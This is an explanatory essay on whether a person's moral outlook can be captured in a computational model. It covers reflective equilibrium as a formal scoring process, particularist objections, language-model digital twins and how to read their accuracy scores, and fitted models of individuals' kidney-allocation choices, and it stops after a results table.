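# Representing a Person's Moral Outlook in a Computational Model: Feasibility and Philosophical Implications

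## What it means to represent a person's moral outlook

A computational model of a person's moral outlook is a description, in a form a computer can use, of how that person judges right and wrong. Given a new case, such as two patients and one available kidney, it returns a verdict that can be compared with the person's own. Psychologists have fitted equations to individual people's judgements since the 1950s, though at first these were the professional judgements of clinicians. Philosophers have asked for much longer whether a few principles underlie a person's many moral opinions. Computer scientists took up the problem for practical reasons. They wanted software that allocates scarce organs as its users would, predicts what an unconscious patient would have chosen, or advises people according to their own values.

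A person's moral outlook includes their judgements about cases, their principles, priorities, reasons and doubts, and their sense of what is morally relevant. A nurse might believe that hospitals should treat the sickest patients first, yet think her ward was wrong last year to make a young father wait, although he was not the sickest. She might also rank need above merit, be unable to decide whether a smoker is partly to blame for his lung disease, and never think to ask where a patient was born. Her sense of what is relevant is probably the easiest part of her outlook to leave out of a model, because the designer of a questionnaire chooses which facts about a patient to include. Her answers can show that she ignores one of those facts, but not that she would have asked about something else.

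### Judgements and principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* explains the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between judgements, which express a person's moral outlook, and principles, which are candidate representations of it. Even a general claim such as "Equality matters more than liberty" is a judgement if someone actually holds it. A principle has to cover more than one case, and somebody (the person, a philosopher or an algorithm) proposes it as an account of what the judgements have in common. The nurse's principle, "sickest first", does not fit her judgement about the young father, so either the principle needs an exception or she needs to change her mind about him. The weights and rules inside a computer model are also guesses about an outlook, and the person's judgements are the evidence for or against them.

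Rawls counted only considered judgements as evidence, meaning those people make with care when they are well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He would also have discarded hesitant judgements. Joseph Raz objected that this looks self-defeating if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity. The encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull from equality and liberty, without much confidence in either. A model that left out those hesitant judgements would make the person look more uniformly extreme than they are. For the purpose of representation, Raz seems right, because a model can keep a hesitant judgement and mark it as hesitant without losing anything.

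A modeller also has to choose between the outlook a person has today and the one they would have after thinking it through. In Rawls's method, people adjust their judgements and principles to one another until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. The procedure is definite enough that philosophers have since built a formal model of it. Rawls allowed that a person's outlook might shift radically in the process. He also conceded that the same person might settle on different principles depending on their initial judgements and the course of the reflection, so there may be several considered outlooks to choose from.

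Some people may hold no general moral principles, including philosophers who oppose moral theory and think ethics should stay local and practical. Members of the public may also hold none, or hold principles that conflict. For both groups, a model that stores many of a person's verdicts and judges new cases by their similarity to the stored ones might represent that person's outlook more faithfully than any list of rules.

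### Accuracy, fidelity and endorsement

One can hold a model of somebody's outlook to at least three standards:

- *Predictive accuracy* is the share of the person's answers that the model gets right, counting only answers that played no part in building it.
- *Process fidelity* is how far the model reaches its verdicts by the considerations and rules the person actually uses.
- *Reflective endorsement* is the person's acceptance, after thought, that the model states what they stand for.

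A model can predict a person's choices accurately while using a rule that she doesn't use and would reject. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who, when choosing which patient should get a kidney, consider whether a patient has dependents but not how many. Suppose one such person prefers a patient with dependents to one without, and otherwise picks whoever would gain more years of life. A model of her favours the patient with more dependents and uses years of life only when the numbers are equal. It is tested on 100 new pairs of patients, in 10 of which both patients have dependents but in different numbers. The model matches her on the other 90. If years of life favour the patient with more dependents in half of those 10 pairs, it also matches her on five of them and scores 95%. But it relies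 on a number she ignores, and if someone showed her its rule that four dependents take priority over three, she would reject it. The score also depends on the mix of cases. If the test contained only pairs in which both patients have dependents but in different numbers, and years of life still favoured the patient with more dependents half the time, the same model would score 50%.

Cousins and colleagues fitted many types of model to the kidney choices of 15 people. A standard method that adds up weighted features averaged 90% accuracy, a small neural network averaged 89%, and their own model, which lets each feature have its own threshold or curve, averaged 90%. These models describe very different ways of deciding, but one could not choose between them on these scores alone.

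Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had already argued that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process. He gave the example of a judge whose ratings fit the formula X + Y. The ratings fit the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY equally well, because the two formulas are equal when the total is positive, so we can't tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performed. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. Hoffman accepted this ambiguity and thought a model need not resemble anything inside the judge. That is reasonable for his two formulas, because they always give the same answer and it doesn't matter which one a model uses. But the two rules about dependents give different answers in some cases, and a test may happen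 to leave out exactly those cases.

How much fidelity matters also depends on the use. Cousins and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough for recommending products online. They want more than accuracy in health care, especially for questions like kidney allocation, where no independent right answer exists and users can check a model only by understanding how it decides. Some users agree. One participant in the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) said of AI systems, "They don't have my thought process," and worried that such a system's priorities might not match the participant's own.

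People can be wrong about how they think, however, which complicates endorsement. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper rated people's sociability from their personality test scores and described his method at length. He said he looked for patterns, read some scores in pairs and mostly ignored middling values. Hoffman built a model from that description, and its output correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. A weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. He studied only one psychologist here, the judgements were not moral, and he warned against generalising. Still, the psychologist would presumably have endorsed the model based on his own account, even though it predicted his ratings no better than the weighted sum did.

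### Beliefs, attitudes and truth

Someone can represent a moral outlook without endorsing it, so an accurate model of a bigot's outlook includes the bigotry. Rawls described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths, and a computer model of an outlook does not presuppose them either. The modeller's work does depend on what kind of mental state a moral judgement is, and philosophers disagree about that.

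Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. A cognitivist can consistently hold that all moral claims are false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are closer to desire or approval. Some think that judging an act wrong is disapproving of it, and others that it is accepting a norm or a plan that rules it out.

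Suppose first that moral judgements are beliefs. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins, 2021) adopts Michael Smith's list of three ways in which they vary. Certitude is how confident the person is. Makins is surer that one should save a drowning child than that he should give most of his wealth to charities overseas. Importance is how right or wrong the person thinks something is. Makins is equally sure that lying and torture are wrong, but he thinks torture is much worse. Robustness is how stable the judgement is over time, as the person reflects and learns. A model that records only that lying and torture are wrong omits importance. Rating how wrong each is from 1 to 10 would capture importance but still omit certitude.

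Smith argued that if judgements are attitudes such as desires, they have no feature that can represent doubt. A desire has only strength and stability, and if its strength represents importance, nothing is left to represent doubt. Makins replies that conflict between attitudes can do so. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on one scale from negative to positive, until K. J. Kaplan proposed in 1972 to measure the two sides separately. On a single scale from −5 to +5, someone whose feelings for and against eating meat are both 4 out of 5 scores zero, and so does someone who has no feelings about it. A model that learns from this scale will treat the two people as identical, although the first is torn and the second does not care. Forced choices between two options record even less, because an answer of "A" does not show how strongly the person also favoured B.

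The attitude view also makes it harder for a model to check an outlook for consistency. Someone who thinks that breaking promises is wrong, and that if it is wrong then so is urging a friend to break one, seems committed to thinking that urging the friend is wrong. If these judgements are beliefs, the conclusion follows by ordinary logic. But a person can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of anything, so the attitude view needs another explanation of why the conclusion follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* discusses such explanations under the name "logic of attitudes". Allan Gibbard's proposal is of a kind that a computer could handle. He represents a judgement by the combinations of facts and norms that it rules out. Judging an act permissible, for example, rules out combining the fact that the act is a lie with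 a norm against lying. A model could then check a person's judgements for consistency by testing whether there is any combination that none of them rules out.

A modeller can avoid having to settle this dispute by measuring confidence, importance and the strength of feeling on each side, which would serve either view. This takes more questions than most studies include.

### Language models and digital twins

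Many recent attempts use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. During training, it learns a great deal about what people in general say, including about right and wrong. It can therefore serve as a rough population model, a model of how people in general answer questions, before it receives any facts about the person being represented. An individual model is built or adjusted with that person's own data.

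There are two common ways to make the adjustment. One is to put the data into the prompt, the text that the system receives with a request. This leaves the system's internal numbers unchanged, and is called few-shot prompting when the prompt includes worked examples, such as ten of the nurse's past verdicts. The other is fine-tuning, which changes those numbers through further training on a smaller, specific set of data. A digital twin is a language model supplied with data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) created its twins by prompting alone, using a written profile of each participant.

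Fine-tuning can improve a model's predictions of a person's answers without giving it more information about that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) predicted how 1,052 U.S. adults answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. One language model got 69.0% of answers right when its prompt contained a person's interview and other survey responses, and 75.2% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data came from other participants and included their answers to the same questions, so the model gained the extra six points by learning more about the survey and how people like these respond to it.

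### How to read a score

A model that only stored a person's answers would reproduce all of them but might not predict the person's answer to a new question. Researchers therefore test models on answers held out from building them. Cousins and colleagues built each person's model from 70% of the choices, tested it on the remaining 30%, and repeated this 20 times. Holding out the exact question is sometimes not enough. Park and colleagues also dropped survey questions that overlapped substantially with others or with the interview, because a model could have answered those by copying.

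Even an honest accuracy score means little by itself. Suppose a person answers a set of moral questions, each with two options, and gives the same answer 80% of the time two weeks later. This is the person's test-retest consistency. A population model predicts 68% of the original answers, and an individual model predicts 72%. The population model uses no data about this person, so the person's own data added four points. In the survey that Park and colleagues used, random guessing would score 35%, and always naming the sample's most common answer scores 59.3%. Their best prompted model reached 72.8%, against a two-week consistency of 79.5%, so the personal material added 13.5 points over naming the most common answer.

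A four-point gain could also easily be luck, since it amounts to two answers on a 50-question test, and chance alone typically moves a score of 72% by about six points. A gain of that size is credible as an average over many people, but it is very weak evidence about any one of them.

Correlations can also make a model look better than it is. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports two kinds. The first measures whether the twins' answers to a single question differ from each other as the real people's do. The second measures whether a single twin's answers rise and fall across questions as the real person's do. A population model predicts the same answer for everyone on a given question, so it can't capture the differences between people that the first kind measures. It can still do well on the second kind, because nearly everyone rates torture as worse than a white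 lie.

It is tempting to read the 80% in the example as the most that any model could achieve, and to conclude that the individual model closed four of the twelve points that were open to it. But 80% is not a true maximum. Suppose that on every question the person has a likelier answer, which they give with the same probability *p* each time, independently of what they said before. Their two answers agree when both are the likelier one or both are the other one, so

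p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80, which gives p ≈ 0.89.

A predictor that always gave the more likely answer would be right about 89% of the time. It would match the person's answers more often than their own retest would, because chance affects both answers in a retest but only the person's answer when it is compared with a prediction.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of equal probabilities. A person who is completely firm on 60% of the questions and chooses at random between two options on the other 40% will also repeat their answers 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but no predictor can then do better than 80%. With two options and independent answers, the ceiling lies between 80% and the figure for equal probabilities. The four points are therefore between about a fifth and a third of the possible improvement. One retest cannot narrow that range, but asking the same questions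 several more times could. People who remember their previous answers will also look more consistent than their opinions are.

A limit of this kind may explain why better theories sometimes improve prediction so little. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) compares two mathematical models of choice. Each was fitted to the choices 142 individuals made on one occasion, then used to predict their choices on another. The more elaborate model fitted most people better, but on average it correctly predicted 74% of choices, against 73% for the other. The paper's explanation is that the choices themselves were partly a matter of chance.

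## Judgements and principles in a formal model

Some critics of reflective equilibrium say the method is too vague or too permissive to be useful. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered them by turning the method into rules that a computer can follow. Their model stores a person's outlook on one topic as two lists, the judgements the person accepts and the principles that organise them. It revises each list in turn until neither changes. The model is more explicit than most attempts to write down an outlook about why a judgement is kept or dropped.

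### What the model contains

The model begins with a pool of sentences about the topic and their negations. Inferential links record which sentences imply which others. The pool and the links stay fixed, so the model cannot represent a person thinking of a new consideration partway through.

A person's *commitments* are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can still conflict because of the links between sentences, as people's judgements often do.

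A *theory* is a set of sentences from the same pool. Each sentence in it counts as a principle, even a verdict about a single case. Unlike the commitments, a theory must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure the quality of a set of commitments and a theory taken together:

- *Account* is how closely the theory's content matches the commitments.
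- *Systematicity* is how much follows from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how far the current commitments preserve the initial ones.

The scores often conflict, because a theory can usually fit more judgements if it has more principles. The model therefore adds them up with weights that sum to 1. Beisbart and colleagues named this total the achievement function:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

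In their examples the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

### The nurse's outlook, step by step

Suppose the nurse from the previous section accepts these five sentences:

- *Sickest*: The sickest patient should always go first.
- *Sepsis*: The woman with sepsis should go before the man with a broken wrist.
- *Asthma*: The child with a severe asthma attack should go before the hospital director with back pain.
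- *Father*: The young father should have gone first.
- *Honesty*: Staff should be honest with patients about how long they will wait.

Given the facts of the cases, *Sickest* implies *Sepsis* and *Asthma*. It also implies that *Father* is false, because the young father was not the sickest patient that day. *Honesty* is not linked to any of the others. The nurse's outlook therefore contains one clash and one isolated judgement.

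For a pool of this size the formulas are:

account = 1 − (m/5)²

systematicity = 1 − ((k − 1)/c)²

faithfulness = 1 − (g/5)²

Here *m* is the weighted number of mismatches. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each sentence in the theory's content that the nurse has no view on adds 0.3. The theory has *k* principles and *c* sentences in its content, and *g* is the number of initial commitments that she has given up or reversed.

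The model first searches for the best theory for her current commitments. *Sickest* alone leaves two mismatches, *Father* and *Honesty*, so its account score is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. Its systematicity is 1 and faithfulness is still 1, so the total is 0.35 × 0.84 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.944. Adding *Honesty* as a second principle raises account to 0.96 and lowers systematicity to 0.96, for a total of 0.964. No other theory scores higher, so the model adopts both principles and moves on to her commitments.

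| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory becomes *Sickest* and *Honesty* | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| 2 | Nurse reverses *Father* | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.974 |
| 3 | Theory becomes *Sickest* alone | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.982 |
| 4 | Nurse gives up *Honesty* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.984 |

After step 4 no further revision raises the total, so the process has reached a fixed point. It is also a global optimum, meaning no other combination of commitments and theory would score higher. Because her commitments also match the theory's content exactly, it meets the model's strictest standard, a full equilibrium.

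The nurse has changed her mind about the young father, which is the kind of revision Rawls had in mind. But she has also stopped having a view on honesty, although nothing she believed counted against it. Keeping *Honesty* would have required a second principle that implies nothing except itself, and with these weights a simpler theory scores higher. Honesty could reasonably be treated as a separate topic with its own pool, but then somebody has to decide where one topic ends and the next begins, and that decision determines which of her judgements the model keeps.

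The model adopts *Honesty* as a principle in step 1 and discards it in step 3 because of the squares in the formulas. While *Father* is still a mismatch, leaving *Honesty* out adds a second mismatch and lowers account by 0.12. Once the nurse has reversed *Father*, leaving *Honesty* out lowers account by only 0.04. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the model likewise adopts an isolated judgement as a second principle and then drops it. Two rival principles in that example fit the initial commitments equally well, and a random choice decides which of them the simulated person ends up with.

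Different weights would have left the nurse with a different outlook. With 0.30 for account, 0.30 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness, she keeps all five sentences, including those that clash, and the process stops at once. With 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, she reverses *Father* but keeps *Honesty*. Beisbart and colleagues did not claim to know the right weights. They suggested that particular weights might be part of the method, that weights might vary with the topic, or that each person might set her own. They also pointed out that the old objection that reflective equilibrium is too conservative can't be settled until someone chooses the weights.

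### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always ends. Each revision either raises the total or changes nothing, so the process can't return to a combination of commitments and theory it has left, and there are only finitely many combinations.

The process may not end at the best available result, because the model revises one list at a time and can get stuck where only changing both at once would help. The simulations used 500 random sets of initial commitments on a single structure of seven sentences and their links. In 95% of the runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. With randomly varied weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a project page from Betz's research group DebateLab@KIT, concludes that the process is likely to lead to a full equilibrium.

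A much larger test makes that conclusion look too strong. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) generated 200 random structures, gave each one 20 random sets of initial commitments, and tried 36 combinations of weights. They tested the original model and three variants this way, for 576,000 set-ups in all. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that, for the original model, 76% of fixed points were global optima, but the process reached only 49% of all global optima. They also found that only 11.5% of global optima were full equilibria.

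The share of fixed points that were global optima ranged from 31% to 98% depending on the weights. But the weights don't explain the gap between the two studies, because the two weightings closest to the original ones gave shares of 57% and 66%, well below the first study's 95%. The gap more likely comes from the structure of the first study, in which each of two principles implied a verdict on four other sentences. Probably few of the random structures suited a simple theory so well.

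The results on consistency are also mixed. In the chapter *Consistency*, 95.9% of the original model's fixed points were consistent when the process started from consistent commitments. When it started from inconsistent ones, only 45.7% were, although people often recommend reflective equilibrium as a way to remove contradictions. These averages count every weighting equally, including some that a thoughtful person might reject. Giving account more weight helped, and the chapter recommends weighting it above faithfulness. The nurse who keeps her clash weights faithfulness above account.

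Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw a general conclusion about the model's performance because its behaviour depended so much on the set-up. They also noted that the original paper gives no reason for the squares in its formulas. In their two variants without the squares, every contradiction disappears if account outweighs faithfulness, and every contradiction stays if the reverse holds.

### From simulated agents to a person

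Both studies use only simulated agents. Their "moral judgements" are abstract symbols, and in the 2024 study both the commitments and the links were chosen at random. The results therefore show how the rules behave but are not evidence about how people reason.

To apply the model to the actual nurse, someone would first have to write the pool of sentences, presumably after long interviews. The pool would have to include the considerations she treats as relevant but never mentions.

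Somebody would also have to decide on the links, for example whether "the sickest patient should always go first" implies anything about a patient who is sicker but beyond help. The nurse might say that she never meant the rule to cover him. The model lets her give up a commitment but not dispute a link, and disputing links is a large part of arguing about ethics.

The model would also have to include her degrees of confidence. The original model treats all commitments alike, so a firm conviction is as easy to give up as a passing thought. Beisbart and colleagues accepted that this is unrealistic and said that weights for individual commitments would be straightforward to add.

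The three weights in the achievement function are harder to obtain. A person can't report that she values systematicity at 0.55. Beisbart and colleagues mentioned that one could fit the weights to an observed change of mind. A researcher might record the nurse's judgements before and after several weeks of reflection and look for weights that reproduce the change. Many combinations of weights would probably fit a single episode, so the researcher would need several episodes, and would then have to test the fitted weights on one that wasn't used in the fitting.

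The number of possible sets of commitments is another obstacle. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view on it, so *n* sentences allow 3ⁿ sets. The nurse's five sentences allow 243. The largest pools in the 2024 study had nine sentences plus their negations and allowed 19,683, and 30 sentences would allow about 206 trillion. The original model searches every possible set each time it revises the commitments. In the *Introduction* to their report, Freivogel and Cacean call this an unrealistic assumption about real people, and they tested variants that change at most one sentence per step. With the original formulas, this narrower search cut the share of fixed points that were global optima from 76% to 33%, and the share fell further as the pools grew.

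Even when applied successfully, the model computes the position the nurse might reach after reflection, not her present verdicts. The natural test is therefore to show her the final list, explain why *Honesty* is no longer on it, and ask whether, on reflection, she endorses the list. She would almost certainly refuse, which would be a reason to change the pool or the weights.

### Can any set of rules capture an outlook?

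Some philosophers would say that better weights can't fix this. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a mature moral outlook is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules captures it. However carefully a person wrote down her rules, he thought, applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases. On his view, a kind person is sensitive to what a situation requires, and this sensitivity is closer to perception than to deduction. If he is right, the nurse may simply have seen what mattered in the young father's case, and the model discarded it at step 2. Her judgement might be neither a mistake nor a sign of some further principle about parents.

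McDowell anticipated the objection that judgement without rules would be arbitrary, and answered it with an example from Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Restating the rule may not help, because he can misunderstand the restatement too. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, continuing a series correctly depends on shared training and responses, and that it is therefore a prejudice to demand a code of rules before we call moral judgement rational.

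This argument works well against the claim that rational people must be consulting a rule, but less well against a computer model of somebody's verdicts. A machine that uses the formula for "add 2" will produce the same numbers as a competent person, whatever that person's competence consists in. The threat to a model comes from McDowell's other claim, that exceptions to the rules will keep turning up.

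Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, gave a reason to expect them. Particularists hold that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy argued that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library. A model that gives "I borrowed it from you" the same weight in every case would misdescribe my reasons.

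But reasons can vary like this and still follow rules, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2005. The rule "Return what you borrow to the lender, unless the lender stole it" covers the library book. Particularists must also claim that the list of exceptions never ends, or at least that nothing guarantees it ends. The book example can't establish that, because a single exception could belong to a short list.

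The formal model deals badly with the kind of outlook particularists describe. It can represent such an outlook, since a verdict about a single case may serve as a principle, but its scoring disfavours it. Suppose a person holds five verdicts with no links between them, and the weights are again 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The process ends with a theory that consists of one of the verdicts, and she keeps only two of the five. She loses the other three because they don't generalise, though a particularist would say they were never supposed to.

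### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children learn words such as "wrong" and "unfair" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new situations, and other people understand them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that if wrong acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the examples would not help with a new case. There must therefore be a pattern, whether or not anyone can state it. Native speakers likewise recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to explain what is wrong with them.

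Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe each situation, so there are 1,048,576 possible situations. If a person's verdicts on these situations followed no pattern, someone who had memorised a thousand of them could only guess at the rest. Yet friends who have seen far fewer than a thousand of her verdicts can often tell what she would think.

Particularists can accept that there is something to learn but deny that it can be identified in non-moral terms. McDowell argued elsewhere that the things a moral concept picks out may look like a shapeless collection to an outsider who doesn't share the concern behind it. On this view, the feature cruel acts share is their cruelty, and a child learns to recognise them by coming to care about what the people around her care about. A particularist can add that the child may judge a new case by its resemblance to earlier ones, with different resemblances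 mattering each time.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that some pattern exists. Most particularists accept that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some ordinary fact, and a child's senses give her only ordinary facts to start from. But their argument doesn't show that the pattern can be stated briefly. It would allow a rule that took a million words to state, which would be useless as a set of principles. Anyone modelling a person needs to know how many of her verdicts it takes to predict the others, which an experiment can measure. If an individual model predicts her held-out answers better than a population model does, her own verdicts contain a pattern that the model has partly learned.

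A model that learns from examples instead of stated rules avoids part of the particularists' objection. Nobody has to write down principles or discard a verdict that doesn't fit them. The model could keep *Father* as an example that affects only its verdicts on very similar cases.

Once training ends, a learned model's numbers are a fixed procedure for turning descriptions into verdicts, so the model still contains the pattern, but in a form that nobody can easily read. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could count the model's success as support for their view. McDowell's prediction that some verdict will eventually strike the nurse as wrong also applies, because a computer follows learned numbers as mechanically as it follows written rules. If a written principle produced the wrong verdict, she could see what had failed and add an exception. She can add the new case to a learned model's examples,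 but she can't easily check what else that changes.

Language models complicate the argument a little. They can process cases described in ordinary words, and their training text includes many uses of words such as "humiliating" and "let down". This gives them access to the moral vocabulary that particularists think a learner needs, and to facts that no questionnaire designer thought to list. But the nurse may use "let down" more strictly than most people do, and the model would need her verdicts to learn how she uses it.

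## Learning one person's choices about who gets a kidney

Researchers have most often used choices about kidneys to test how many of a person's moral judgments a model needs before it can predict the rest. They describe two invented patients who both need a transplant and ask which one should get the only available kidney. Each description lists a few facts, such as how many years of life the patient would gain, how many people depend on them and how much they drink. One person can make several hundred such choices in two weeks, which is enough to fit a model to that person alone.

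Real hospitals also have to consider blood type, distance and the law, so these models could not run a transplant programme. They represent a small part of a person's moral outlook, and the task is about as easy as it can be because the cases are short and similar and the researchers have already decided which facts could matter.

### From choices to weights

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each option has a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more predictable the choice:

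probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To apply this to patients, a modeller can make each score a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Suppose a person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 15 years and has no dependents, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has two.

score of A = 0.1 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

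score of B = 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

The model therefore predicts that she will choose B, but without much confidence. Her weights also imply that one dependent counts as much as five years of life.

A computer estimates these weights from her choices, without asking her for them. It starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to make the choices she actually made as probable as possible under the model. If she picks A in this pair, the weight on years goes up a little relative to the weight on dependents. A few hundred choices are enough to estimate the weights fairly well.

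The ratio between the weights describes her priorities, and their overall size describes how reliably she acts on them. Doubling the weights to 0.2 and 1.0 keeps the exchange rate the same but lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.38 to 0.27. Small weights could mean that she is torn, that she was clicking through the questions too fast, or that she cares about something the descriptions leave out, and the formula treats all three as the same randomness.

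Now suppose she cares only whether a patient has any dependents. Patient B's two dependents then add 0.5 instead of 1.0, both patients score 1.5, and the probability of choosing A is 0.50. More data would not correct the weighted sum, because a single weight per dependent counts the first and second dependents equally. The best-fitting weight therefore understates the effect of the first and overstates the effect of the second.

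### How people say they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 to find out whether people decide by anything like a weighted sum. The interviewees first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices aloud. The interviewers made up the first pair during the interview so that two facts the person had just called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everybody and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. The interviewees also disagreed about these two pairs, with 14 of the 20 choosing the same patient in one and 12 in the other.

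Half of the interviewees treated at least one fact as something other than a steady scale, for example by using a threshold. After the interviewers mentioned that dialysis patients live five to ten years on average, several people counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. One person considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and said that if one child or two lost a parent, the suffering was "enormous in both situations".

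Seven people ignored a fact they considered relevant because the two patients differed too little on it. One set aside a two-year difference in waiting time and went by life expectancy instead. For others, the importance of one fact depended on another, so that a patient's children counted only if they were young.

In hard cases, eight people based their decision on a single prominent fact, while four added up points for each patient. One choice was between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. After some agonising, one interviewee chose the patient who would gain 20 years. Another thought the pluses and minuses cancelled out and gave the kidney to whoever had waited longest.

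The interviewers also showed people five descriptions of ways to decide, including going with one's gut and following if-then rules. Many said assigning weights was closest to what they did, but they could only say which weights were larger, not what the weights were. Some mixed up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

Four people changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count but, when stuck on a hard choice between two patients, began to use them as a sign of how well each would live after surgery. A model fitted to this person's answers from before and after the change would average two different views. Six people lacked confidence in some of their judgements, and several wanted to know more about the patients. Someone who imagines the missing details may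 imagine different ones next time, and then choose differently between the same two patients.

Twenty volunteers making three choices each can show that such rules exist, but not how common they are. Like Hoffman's psychologist, people may describe a more elaborate method than is needed to explain their answers. A person who reports a threshold may still choose as if there were none. We can test this by building thresholds into a model and seeing whether it predicts the person's choices better.

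### A model that edits the facts first

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues built such a model, which works in two stages. First, an *editing rule* converts each fact about a patient into a contribution to that patient's score. For example, a rule that turns 0, 1 and 2 dependents into 0, 0.5 and 0.5 reflects only whether the patient has any dependents, and a rule that turns every number of past crimes into 0 leaves them out of the score. Second, the model adds up each patient's contributions and compares the two totals, much as in the Bradley-Terry formula. An editing rule can also depend on one other fact about the patient, which the fitting procedure picks for each person whose choices are modeled, so years of life can count for more when a patient has no dependents.

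This form follows from a handful of assumptions, or axioms, about how the probabilities of a person's choices fit together:

- *Complementarity*: the order of the two patients makes no difference. If she chooses A over B with probability 0.38, she chooses B with probability 0.62, whichever patient comes first on the screen.
- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C depends only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
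- *Noninteractive compositionality*: the effect of changing two facts about a patient depends only on the effects of changing each one alone.
- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the same holds once certain other facts, the context, are fixed.

A further technical condition requires that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair of patients. Together with complementarity and weak transitivity, it implies that each patient has a single score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the Bradley-Terry curve, this means the odds multiply. If she favours A over B by 3 to 2, and B over C by 3 to 2, she must favour A over C by 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. Noninteractive compositionality adds that each fact has its own editing rule and that the score is the sum of the results. The conditional version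 lets those rules vary with the context. If every editing rule is a straight line, the model reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

Weak transitivity rules out the pruning of small differences. For example, a person choosing between patients might ignore a difference of two years in waiting time but not one of four. If three patients are alike except that they have waited two, four and six years, she is indifferent between the first and second, and between the second and third, so both probabilities are 0.5. Under weak transitivity, two probabilities of 0.5 must always combine to give 0.5, because they do so when all three patients are identical. Yet she prefers the third patient to the first, so the model can only approximate her choices. Seven of the 20 interviewees described pruning of this sort.

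Cousins and colleagues concede that people break their axioms, and they wonder whether a model that forbids this represents how people actually decide or an idealised version of it. "Idealised" seems too generous a word for a model that forbids pruning, because people have good reason not to decide between two lives on the basis of a small difference.

They tested the model on choices from two groups of people. The 15 people in one group had each made about 383 usable choices, and the 40 in the other had each made about 330. They also generated 1,000 choices for each of five invented decision-makers who followed known rules. The table gives the average share of held-out choices that each type of model predicted correctly.

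| Model, fitted separately to each person | 15 people | 40 people | Invented decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model (better version) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Bradley-Terry with scores from a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Five most similar past choices | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

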